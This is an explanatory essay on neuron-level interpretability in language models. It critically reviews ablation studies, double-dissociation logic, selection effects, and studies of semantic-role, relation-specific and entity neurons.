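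The difference looks much starker if the test records only whether the model's answer is right. Suppose the model answers correctly when at least 12 units remain. Removing neurons 1 and 2 leaves A with 9 units and B with 15, so the model fails completely on A and shows no impairment on B. Removing neurons 5 and 6 has the reverse effect. The threshold creates this pattern. If the model needed only 8 units, neither lesion would have any visible effect, and if it needed 16, the model would fail on both concepts after either lesion.

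A language model's most probable word has a threshold of this kind, since it changes only when another word becomes more probable. More test items help if they differ in difficulty. If the units needed are spread evenly from 0 to 18, removing neurons 1 and 2 makes the model fail on 50 per cent of the items for A and 17 per cent of those for B, which matches the true losses. If every item needs between 10 and 14 units, as might happen with sentences built from one template, the failure rates are 100 and 0 per cent. Reporting both whether the answer changed and how much the probability of the right answer changed is safer.

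### How choosing the top neurons builds in the result

Neurons 1 and 2 contribute most to A, and neurons 5 and 6 contribute most to B. Researchers usually choose neurons to ablate in roughly this way, and that choice alone can guarantee a crossover.

Let *S*_A be the *k* neurons that contribute most to A, and *S*_B the *k* neurons that contribute most to B. Removing *S*_A harms A more than removing any other *k* neurons does, including *S*_B. Likewise, removing *S*_B harms B more than removing *S*_A does. This is true of any contributions, as long as they add up, the two sets differ and there are no ties. It also requires that the researchers test the neurons on the same items they used to choose them, or that the contributions are the same on new items.

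A double dissociation can appear even when the contributions are random and the model has no organisation by concept. Suppose a model has thousands of neurons, and each one's contributions to A and B are drawn independently from an exponential distribution, so most are small and a few are large. The top 5 per cent of neurons for A then make up about 20 per cent of the total for A but only 5 per cent of the total for B. Removing them harms A four times as much as B, and removing the top neurons for B does the reverse.

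The same arithmetic weakens one result in Wu and colleagues' experiment on Chinese and English neurons. Their pooled test, which was positive in all 17 models, added two differences: how much more removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese than English, and how much more removing the English neurons harmed English than Chinese. Rearranging the four terms gives the two comparisons in the proof above. If their estimates of each neuron's importance were accurate and the effects roughly added up, the choice of neurons would by itself make this sum positive. The two differences are more informative separately, because selection doesn't guarantee that each is positive.

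Testing on new items guards against choosing neurons whose high scores were due to chance. But it doesn't remove the kind of separation seen in the random model, where each neuron's contributions are arbitrary but stable. A better comparison would sort the test items into arbitrary groups, choose the top neurons for each group in the same way, and check whether the real categories give a larger gap. Wang and colleagues did something similar for their patients by shuffling the labels on words.

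*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for comparisons of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted those situations. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues say that several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For an agent neuron, these could include arbitrary groups of sentences and an untrained copy of the model.

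### Separable sets, separate sets and single-concept neurons

A double dissociation that selection can't explain supports the conclusion that the model has *separable sets*, meaning that removing one set of neurons harms A more than B and removing another does the reverse. The six neurons meet this condition. Separable sets can be useful for controlling a model, since an engineer who wants to weaken A needs only a set whose removal harms A more than B.

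A double dissociation doesn't show that the model has *separate sets*, in which no neuron that contributes to A also contributes to B. To support that claim, researchers would have to show on a graded measure that removing the neurons for A leaves B unaffected. Even that result can mislead. If one of the neurons for A adds 2 units to B and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves B unchanged, although each contributes to B. Self-repair can also hide a loss. Ablating the neurons one at a time and in different combinations would expose some of these cases.

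A double dissociation between A and B also does not show that the model has *single-concept neurons*, which contribute to only one of all the concepts the model handles. Suppose neurons 1 to 3 contribute 6 units each to agents and nothing to locations, while neurons 4 to 6 do the reverse. The two sets are separate, but neuron 1 might also contribute to French spelling and cooking terms. An experiment that tests only agents and locations could not detect this. A cross-ablation matrix with more categories would be a stricter test, but only for the categories it includes.

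### Neurons or learned features?

If superposition is widespread, neurons may be the wrong units to sort into categories. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons in large language models rarely matched a clean feature. Cammarata cites two discouraging results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

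Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or learned feature, represents one concept, but Arora and colleagues point out that learned features can be polysemantic too.

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons were really worse than learned features by looking for circuits, small sets of units that produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right form of a verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their estimated effect on this choice, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They replaced all the other units' activations with averages and calculated

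faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (model − floor)

Each term is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. "Circuit" is this difference when only the chosen units work normally, "model" is the difference for the intact model, and "floor" is the difference when every unit is set to its average value. For example, values of 3.6, 4 and 0 would give a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

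A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of learned features were no smaller. Earlier researchers got worse results for neurons partly because they compared learned features with the entries of the feed-forward block's output, each of which mixes the contributions of all the block's neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those entries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reports that neurons are also nearly as easy to interpret as learned features.

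A small circuit can contain neurons that serve more than one concept. Arora and colleagues also studied how a model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic labels. One neuron in the group they called "Dallas" responded primarily to Houston, and one in the group "say Austin" had a label about words ending in "un". Both neurons seem to help with this question, but "Dallas neuron" and "Austin neuron" would be poor names for them.

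The problem with the six neurons would also arise with learned features. Six features with the same contributions to A and B would produce the same double dissociation, and choosing the top features for each concept would favour that result just as strongly.

### The case that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. When the network had less capacity, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated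 ones.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job for each sign would count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on which weak activations are ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks that neurons tend to start responding to related concepts like these during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

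This matters for ablation because zeroing the *Titanic* neuron removes its weak responses along with its strong ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that weak responses have little effect. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. But an average can hide a large loss in a rare category, as it did for the unit that responded to beds.

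Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and effects within the model, rather than by the texts' topics. They found that most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. Random text is an easy comparison, though. A harder test would be to distinguish a neuron for locations from one for times or prepositions. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

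Researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
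|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also found that neurons in experts can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Neither sparsity study directly tests whether a neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could be active on few tokens and still serve several unrelated concepts.

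### Sorting neurons by what they write

Whether a neuron appears to serve several concepts also depends on whether researchers examine its input or output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings: questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron link it to both computing and religion, so a cross-ablation matrix organised by topic could show spillover between the two even though the neuron consistently promotes the same word.

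Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is lower than one might expect from the superposition account, but neurons could still serve different concepts on different occasions, as a gated neuron can when its sign changes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they show that neurons can be useful without being perfect detectors. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

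The amount of mixing also depends on how a model is trained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed so that only a limited number of neurons can be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to judge whether new texts would activate the neuron. Its accuracy was 87 per cent for this model's neurons and about 61 per cent for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A taxonomy that works in one model may therefore not work as well in another.

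### Taking one neuron apart

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) keeps the neuron but divides its weights into parts. Its method, ROTATE, first calculates how strongly a neuron's vector favours or suppresses each token in the vocabulary. It then searches for a nearby direction that acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest, and sets those few tokens aside before searching again. After 50 rounds, it has produced a list of these directions, called vocabulary channels, for the neuron. The search needs only the model's weights, not any text.

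They applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, and ablated single channels. If **w** is the neuron's vector and **v** is a channel of length 1, the ablation replaces **w** with

**w** − (**w** · **v**)**v**

They then prompted the model to put the neuron's writer vector into words, before and after the ablation. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in the answers, while removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with wide variation. Two channels can therefore form a double dissociation inside a single neuron, which ordinary ablation would treat as one unit.

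Part of this separation follows from the method, as it does when researchers choose the top neurons for each concept. In a test of the detectors, Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text to the channel that matched it best and compared the effect of removing that channel with that of removing others. If **x** is the residual vector for the text, removing a channel lowers the detector's total by (**w** · **v**)(**v** · **x**). The best-matching channel has the largest **v** · **x** by definition, so removing it tends to have the largest effect. The size of the difference is more informative. Removing the matching channel reduced the activation almost to zero, while removing another left it nearly unchanged.

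The channels also left much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. When a language model was asked to choose which of five channel descriptions explained an activation, it picked the matching one in 49 to 60 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and learned features from sparse autoencoders gave 36 to 49 per cent.

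## Do neurons labelled with semantic roles pass the test?

In "On Monday the nurse quietly woke the doctor in the lobby", the nurse is the agent and the doctor is the patient, while "on Monday" gives the time, "in the lobby" the location and "quietly" the manner. An agent neuron would have to pick out the nurse in this sentence and the doctor in "The nurse was woken by the doctor". It would therefore need information about the grammar of the whole sentence, whereas a neuron that promotes "John" deals with a single word.

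In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues looked for information about semantic roles using 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained classifiers to judge from a model's activations whether the same person did the giving in two sentences, then tested them on constructions left out of the training. In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, most classifiers scored below 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The best one, for a layer of GPT-2, ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on the constructions. The attention weights of one head in BERT did better, at 79 per cent. The activation classifiers read whole layers of the residual stream, so feed-forward neurons for agents could still exist, but roles seem easier to find in attention.

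A probe can also succeed without detecting roles in general. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports probes that decoded a noun's role with up to 98.9 per cent accuracy for pairs of nouns used in training. But probes trained on pairs such as doctor and nurse and tested on driver and passenger were only about 30 per cent accurate at the end of the sentence, well below chance. At the noun itself, probes on the full residual stream reached 59 to 64 per cent on new pairs, no better than probes on a random part of it.

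### How principal components picked the neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models on Wikipedia, ranging from 0.4 to 56.7 million parameters excluding embeddings. Each model then learned to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the right words in a sentence. With their pre-trained layers frozen, the models scored 36 to 45 per cent, compared with 24 to 26 per cent for models with random frozen layers, which is fairly good evidence that roles are decodable.

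The claims about neurons rest instead on the principal components that differed between roles, from which Griffiths and Musolesi took up to 20 neurons per layer. These components can differ for reasons that have little to do with the roles themselves. The question comes before the sentence in the model's input, and its first word often reveals the role, since "when" indicates a time and "where" a location. A neuron that responded to the word "when" could therefore be mistaken for a time neuron. In the 3.2-million-parameter model, the agent, location and manner neurons were concentrated in the first two of four layers, where the model has had little chance to combine words. This is consistent with the neurons responding to question words, but doesn't confirm it.

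The most selective agent neuron in that model had a selectivity of 40.7, meaning that its average activation for agents was 40.7 times its average over all roles. A ratio this large can arise merely because positive and negative activations almost cancel in the overall average. About a fifth of the test items are agents, so if activations were never negative, the overall average would be at least a fifth of the agent average and the ratio could not exceed 5 (or about 8, if each role counts equally). But these models use GELU, an activation function that can give slightly negative values. Averages of 0.05 for agents and −0.01 for everything else would give an overall average of 0.002 and a ratio of 25.

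The neurons' activity also gives weak support for the groups. Neurons with the same role label had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons with different labels, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

### One or two answers

To test the labels, Griffiths and Musolesi set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model on the questions, and scored it on questions about that role. Removing the time neurons lowered the time score at every scale, by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points. Removing the agent neurons lowered the agent score by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing the location neurons did not change the location score, and removing the manner neurons either left the manner score unchanged or raised it by 3.8 points. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons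 matter at every scale, while agent neurons help small models but interfere with large ones.

The percentages fit a test of 500 items in which each answer was simply right or wrong. If that is how the scoring worked, the numbers of correct answers before and after each removal were:

| Role (number of items) | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (104) | 3 → 0 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 15 | 10 → 25 |
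| Time (41) | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 10 → 9 | 5 → 3 |
| Location (28) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Manner (26) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Damaging the time neurons shifts the score by one or two answers in each model. All four changes go in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in eight. Griffiths and Musolesi fine-tuned each damaged model only once, and fine-tuning an intact model again with a different random seed could easily change an answer or two. The result is therefore only weak evidence that these neurons matter for time questions.

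The location and manner results are floor effects, because an intact model that gets no more than one item right can hardly score lower. The test could therefore hardly have detected neurons specialised for these roles, so it gives little support to Griffiths and Musolesi's suggestion that there may be none. When they removed whole layers, location scores fell by as much as 17 points in the smallest model, so they evidently had a version of the test on which the intact model scored high enough for a loss to show.

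All the scores in the neuron experiment are strangely low. The largest intact model got 5.4 per cent of the 500 items right, although it scored 65.8 per cent in the main experiment after full fine-tuning. The main experiment gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. It is hard to infer how much a neuron matters in a model that works from how much it matters in one that gets almost every question wrong.

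### Did removing agent neurons help only agents?

The gain of 14.4 points is 15 more correct answers, which is too many for a couple of lucky guesses. But Griffiths and Musolesi report only how each removal affected its own role and the overall score. They don't report the effect on each of the other roles, so there is no cross-ablation matrix. Subtracting the own-role answers from the total at least shows what happened to everything else in the largest model:

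| Neurons removed | Correct answers, own role | Correct answers, all other items |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 → 25 | 17 → 31 |
| Time | 5 → 3 | 22 → 29 |
| Location | 1 → 1 | 26 → 32 |
| Manner | 0 → 1 | 27 → 49 |

The model got better overall whichever neurons Griffiths and Musolesi removed. Removing the manner neurons added 22 correct answers on questions unrelated to manner. They attribute the gains to interference between roles, which may be right. But all four comparisons use the same intact model, which did worse than the next smaller one (5.4 against 7.6 per cent), although it had done slightly better in the main experiment. If its one fine-tuning run went badly, every ablation would look beneficial.

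The time neurons come closest to a dissociation, with two fewer correct answers on time questions and seven more on all other questions. Showing a double dissociation between agents and times would also require knowing how the agent neurons affect time questions and how the time neurons affect agent questions. The results don't report either effect separately, only a total for all questions outside each group's own role.

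### Damage before learning

Griffiths and Musolesi zeroed the neurons before fine-tuning, so the model could learn to answer the questions without them. This is more like a brain injury in infancy than a stroke in an adult. Children with early damage to the left hemisphere often learn to speak nearly normally, while similar damage in adults often causes lasting aphasia. A child's recovery shows that other tissue can take over language, but it doesn't rule out that the damaged tissue would otherwise have been involved.

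Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, showed that a language model can quickly relearn a concept after losing the neurons most selective for it. They trained DistilBERT, a small model, to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then zeroed the half of its neurons most selective for place names. Its score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but returned to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The lost concept had partly moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to something similar.

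In DistilGPT2, the same procedure lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, and eight passes of retraining then raised it to 0.507. Removing a random half of the neurons initially lowered the score more, from 0.443 to 0.219. So extra training can make a damaged model better than the original, and the neurons most selective for a concept can matter less to the task than random ones.

This makes the null results for the role neurons even weaker evidence than the floor effects alone would. A loss that persisted after fine-tuning would be more convincing, since it would mean the model couldn't learn to compensate for the damage, but it would need to be larger than two answers.

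### GPT-2 and Pythia

Griffiths and Musolesi avoided this problem in their replications. They took pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models, froze their weights and trained only a small component to mark the answers. They then zeroed the selected neurons and tested the models without further training. They ran the test with five random seeds and compared the results with those from removing random neurons. The table gives the change in each role's score in percentage points, with the standard deviation across seeds.

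| Model | Agent neurons removed, agent score | Time neurons removed, time score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 ± 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 ± 0.7 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

Removing random neurons changed the average scores by no more than 0.4 points. This is much better evidence than the results from the custom models, and it shows that the selected agent neurons matter for agent questions in the smallest model of each family.

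The effect fades in larger models, but it doesn't reverse. A change of +0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 is no sign of a benefit, so the 14.4-point gain remains a single unreplicated result. The effect may fade simply because of the limit of 20 neurons per layer, which is 3.9 per cent of a layer in the smallest custom model and 0.65 per cent in the largest. The larger models therefore lose a smaller share of their neurons, and they may also have more redundant ones.

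Removing the time neurons had no clear effect in the smaller GPT-2, so they did not matter "at every scale" here. The two GPT-2 rows do not show a double dissociation, even though agent neurons were important in one model and time neurons in the other. The two models have different neurons, and each number measures only how removing a set affects that set's own role, so the table does not compare one set's effects on two roles.

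The random controls show that removing a few neurons at random doesn't do the same damage. They don't confirm that the effect is specific to a role, although Griffiths and Musolesi also say they do. Neurons that a model needs for every kind of question would pass this control just as easily as neurons that it needs only for questions about agents. The method also tends to select neurons whose activations vary a lot, so a fairer control would use neurons that are equally variable but don't distinguish between roles.

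*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compares roles with each other, but it studies attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks rather than individual neurons. It uses pairs of prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a goal ("office"), and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument ("truck"). For each of eight roles, including time and location, it estimates which components of Pythia-1B produce the right continuation. The roles relied on largely different components. This makes it more likely that location has at least some specialised components, but low overlap does not establish a dissociation, because components that matter most for one role may still matter somewhat for another. These sentences also signal the role through the preposition, so a circuit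 for goals could be a circuit for continuing after "to".

### Relations tested against each other

A study of factual knowledge comes much closer to making the comparison missing for the role neurons. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a person's father and a star's constellation, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000 for each relation. They used a broader definition of "neuron" than usual, counting the two detectors of a gated neuron separately and including each entry of a feed-forward block's output. The smaller model has 835,584 of these units, so 3,000 is about 0.4 per cent of them.

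They then zeroed each set in the trained model and tested it on 50 new facts per relation, which shared no names with the facts used to choose the units. Accuracy on the set's own relation dropped noticeably in most cases. Zeroing 3,000 random units, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. They also tested every set on every relation, which gives a 12-by-12 cross-ablation matrix for each model.

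In the matrices, removing the units for one relation often affected answers about others. In both models, removing the units for which sport a person plays also harmed answers about the person's position, but removing the units for position didn't harm answers about the sport. That makes sense if the model has to work out the sport before it can name the position. Removing the units for fathers harmed answers about mothers, and in the smaller model the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 11. Some removals improved answers about other relations. For example, both models did slightly better on the locations of company headquarters without the units for chief executives.

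Liu and colleagues chose their units by activity, which doesn't guarantee a crossover the way choosing the neurons that contribute most does. Their results are good evidence that many of these relations have separable sets of units, but also evidence that at least some don't, and they don't show that any single unit serves only one relation. The choice to remove 3,000 units favours a clean result, because Liu and colleagues settled on that number partly because average accuracy on other relations stays stable up to about that point. When they removed 50,000 units chosen for company headquarters, accuracy on *every* relation approached zero.

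The researchers argue that only the relation can explain the losses, since the old and new facts have no names in common. But the prompts used to choose the units and those used to test them both contain "the CEO", so some units might respond to that word. A translation test partly answers this objection. Units chosen with English prompts usually also affected answers in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, which a detector for English wording would not do. An exception occurred in the larger model, where removing the units for a landmark's country wiped out the English answers but not the German ones.

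The labels also don't carry over well from one model to the other. Removing the units for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one, although Liu and colleagues found both sets of units with the same method.

### Nouns, verbs and everything at once

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, report a larger effect from a weaker design. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences whose next word had to be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb. They then selected the 5,228 neurons (1.1 per cent of the total) that often contributed strongly to the predicted word and did so unevenly across the four categories. Removing these neurons changed the category of the predicted word in 41.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 3.6 per cent for an equal number of random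 neurons in each layer.

| Expected next word | Category changed, key neurons removed (%) | Category changed, random neurons removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37 | 0.85 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |

This shows that the selected neurons strongly affect what kind of word comes next. But the experiment appears to have removed the neurons for all four categories together, so the table reports four effects of a single lesion. It doesn't show that removing only the noun neurons would harm nouns more than verbs. In neuropsychology, the evidence for a difference between nouns and verbs includes patients who have more trouble with one than with the other.

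The larger effect on adjectives can't replace that comparison. Adjectives may be easier to displace because a noun can often come where the adjective would, as in "a (red) car".

The classifier in the same study doesn't provide the missing evidence. It identified the next word's category with 91 per cent accuracy from 97 neurons in the last layer, but its inputs recorded which neurons had contributed most to the model's prediction, so they were computed partly from the answer the classifier had to guess.

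The random control is also easy to beat. Saki Norouzi and colleagues first selected neurons for their influence on the output, and removing thousands of influential neurons could disrupt a model's predictions in general, including their grammar. A harder control could use the 1,395 neurons that their last statistical filter excluded when it reduced 6,623 influential neurons to 5,228. The excluded neurons often contributed to predictions but showed no significant link to a category. If removing them changed the category much less often than removing an equal number of the key neurons from the same layers, general influence would be a less likely explanation for the effect.

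## Do neurons labelled with particular people pass the test?

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", which would each respond to one particular person or thing, such as someone's grandmother. Yona and colleagues set out to test this idea in language models. The claim that a model has a neuron for Barack Obama is bolder than the claim that it has a set of 3,000 units for chief executives, but it is easier to check because it concerns one neuron and one name.

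### Neurons for celebrities

The best-known evidence from the brain comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight of these patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects while recording from the medial temporal lobe, part of which HM had lost. One neuron fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own but barely responded to 80 other pictures. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

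Neurons like these, now called concept cells, are selective, but each probably responds to more than one concept. Of the 51 recorded units that responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, eight responded to two different people or objects. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also reasoned that if each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows, they would have been unlikely to find a picture that made one respond in a half-hour session. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite an estimate that each concept involves fewer than a million of the region's billion or so neurons, and that each neuron helps to represent 50 to 150 concepts. They regard these figures as upper bounds.

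All of this evidence comes from recording neurons, not from damage to them. If about a million neurons respond to Jennifer Aniston, losing the one near the electrode would probably make no difference. Patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so researchers think the cells serve memory rather than perception.

Artificial person neurons first attracted wide attention in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a Donald Trump neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. They labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90 per cent of those that activated the neuron most strongly were related to Trump. But it also fired, more weakly, for close colleagues such as Mike Pence, and an Obama neuron fired for Michelle Obama.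 They describe the person as "simply the tallest peak" in such a neuron's landscape of associations. Most people whom CLIP recognised had no neuron of their own. The researchers also could not find a San Francisco neuron, although OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was from the city.

### How to find an entity cell

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They sorted them into 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each entity, they recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name in prompts about it, and converted each activation into a score *z*, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

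*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + 0.000001)

and took the top one as the candidate entity cell. Suppose a neuron has *z* scores of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Trump. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so *S* is about 121. Scores of 4 and 20 have a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so *S* is only 18. The formula therefore rewards neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it.

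It can also rank neurons highly when they barely respond to the name but do so consistently. A neuron with scores of 2.00 and 2.02 gets an *S* of about 404 and ranks above both of the others. More prompts would make such accidents rarer, but Yona and colleagues used only two per entity, which they list as a limitation, and the model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-7B, has over half a million neurons among which a coincidence could occur.

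In that model, 99 per cent of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the entity in those layers, before it looks up any facts. The formula's preference for steady neurons may partly explain the concentration in early layers, which have taken in little of the surrounding prompt, so changes in the prompt affect their neurons less. But it can't fully explain it, because the same formula usually picked neurons from a wider range of layers, and deeper ones, in models outside the Qwen family.

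### Multiplying Obama by minus three

To test whether the model depends on a candidate cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by a number between 1, which changes nothing, and −3. They measured recall by comparing the probabilities of correct answers with the probabilities of the same answers for unfamiliar names. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompts fluently.

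Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than removing the neuron. Suppose the Obama cell has an activation of 10 at Obama's name and 0.1 at Trump's. Zeroing it would change these activations by 10 and 0.1. Multiplying it by −3 would change them by 40 and 0.4, to −30 and −0.3. At Obama's name, the neuron would then subtract three times its usual output from the residual stream, which it would never do in normal use. The result for a multiplier near 0 is therefore more relevant than the result at −3 to the claim that the model needs the neuron.

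The example also shows why Trump is an easy control. The intervention multiplies the neuron's activation, so it does almost nothing where the neuron is nearly inactive. Trump's score of 0.996 therefore confirms that the neuron is nearly inactive at Trump's name, but it doesn't show what an equally large change in activation would do there. Perhaps any change of that size garbles the name it acts on, in which case a neuron with no special connection to Obama could produce the same amnesia. A better control would apply a multiplier of −3 to other neurons that are equally active at Obama's name. Yona and colleagues don't describe such a control.

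Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed the test, meaning that recall fell substantially for the cell's own entity without destabilising the model. The researchers call these cells "trustworthy". Cells for people passed less often (26 of 48) than cells for places (56 of 82). The cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed. None of the 16 candidates in the first layer passed, which would make sense if the formula had picked some of them only because they were steady.

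The count of 131 passing neurons is hard to interpret without knowing how many would pass by chance. The next experiment uses only these neurons, so every neuron in it has already shown the effect its label predicts.

Each passing cell shows only a single dissociation, so facts about Obama might be easier to disrupt than facts about Trump. That explanation would be unlikely for all 131 passing cells if the entities had served as controls for each other, because they can't all be easier to disrupt than each other. But the paper names only Trump as a control in this model and doesn't state how many controls the other cells had. Trump's own cell is among the 131, so ablating it presumably impaired recall about Trump. To complete the double dissociation, ablating it would also have to leave recall about Obama intact, and Yona and colleagues don't report whether it did.

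### Turning on one cell

The injection experiment is more convincing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the residual vector at X to the average for many entities. They then set a single neuron to its value when the real name is present, or to an amplified version of that value. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

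There were 262 questions for the 131 cells, and the model could answer 109 of them when it saw the real name. On those 109, injecting the entity's own cell produced a correct answer 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when injecting another entity's cell or none. Injecting the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

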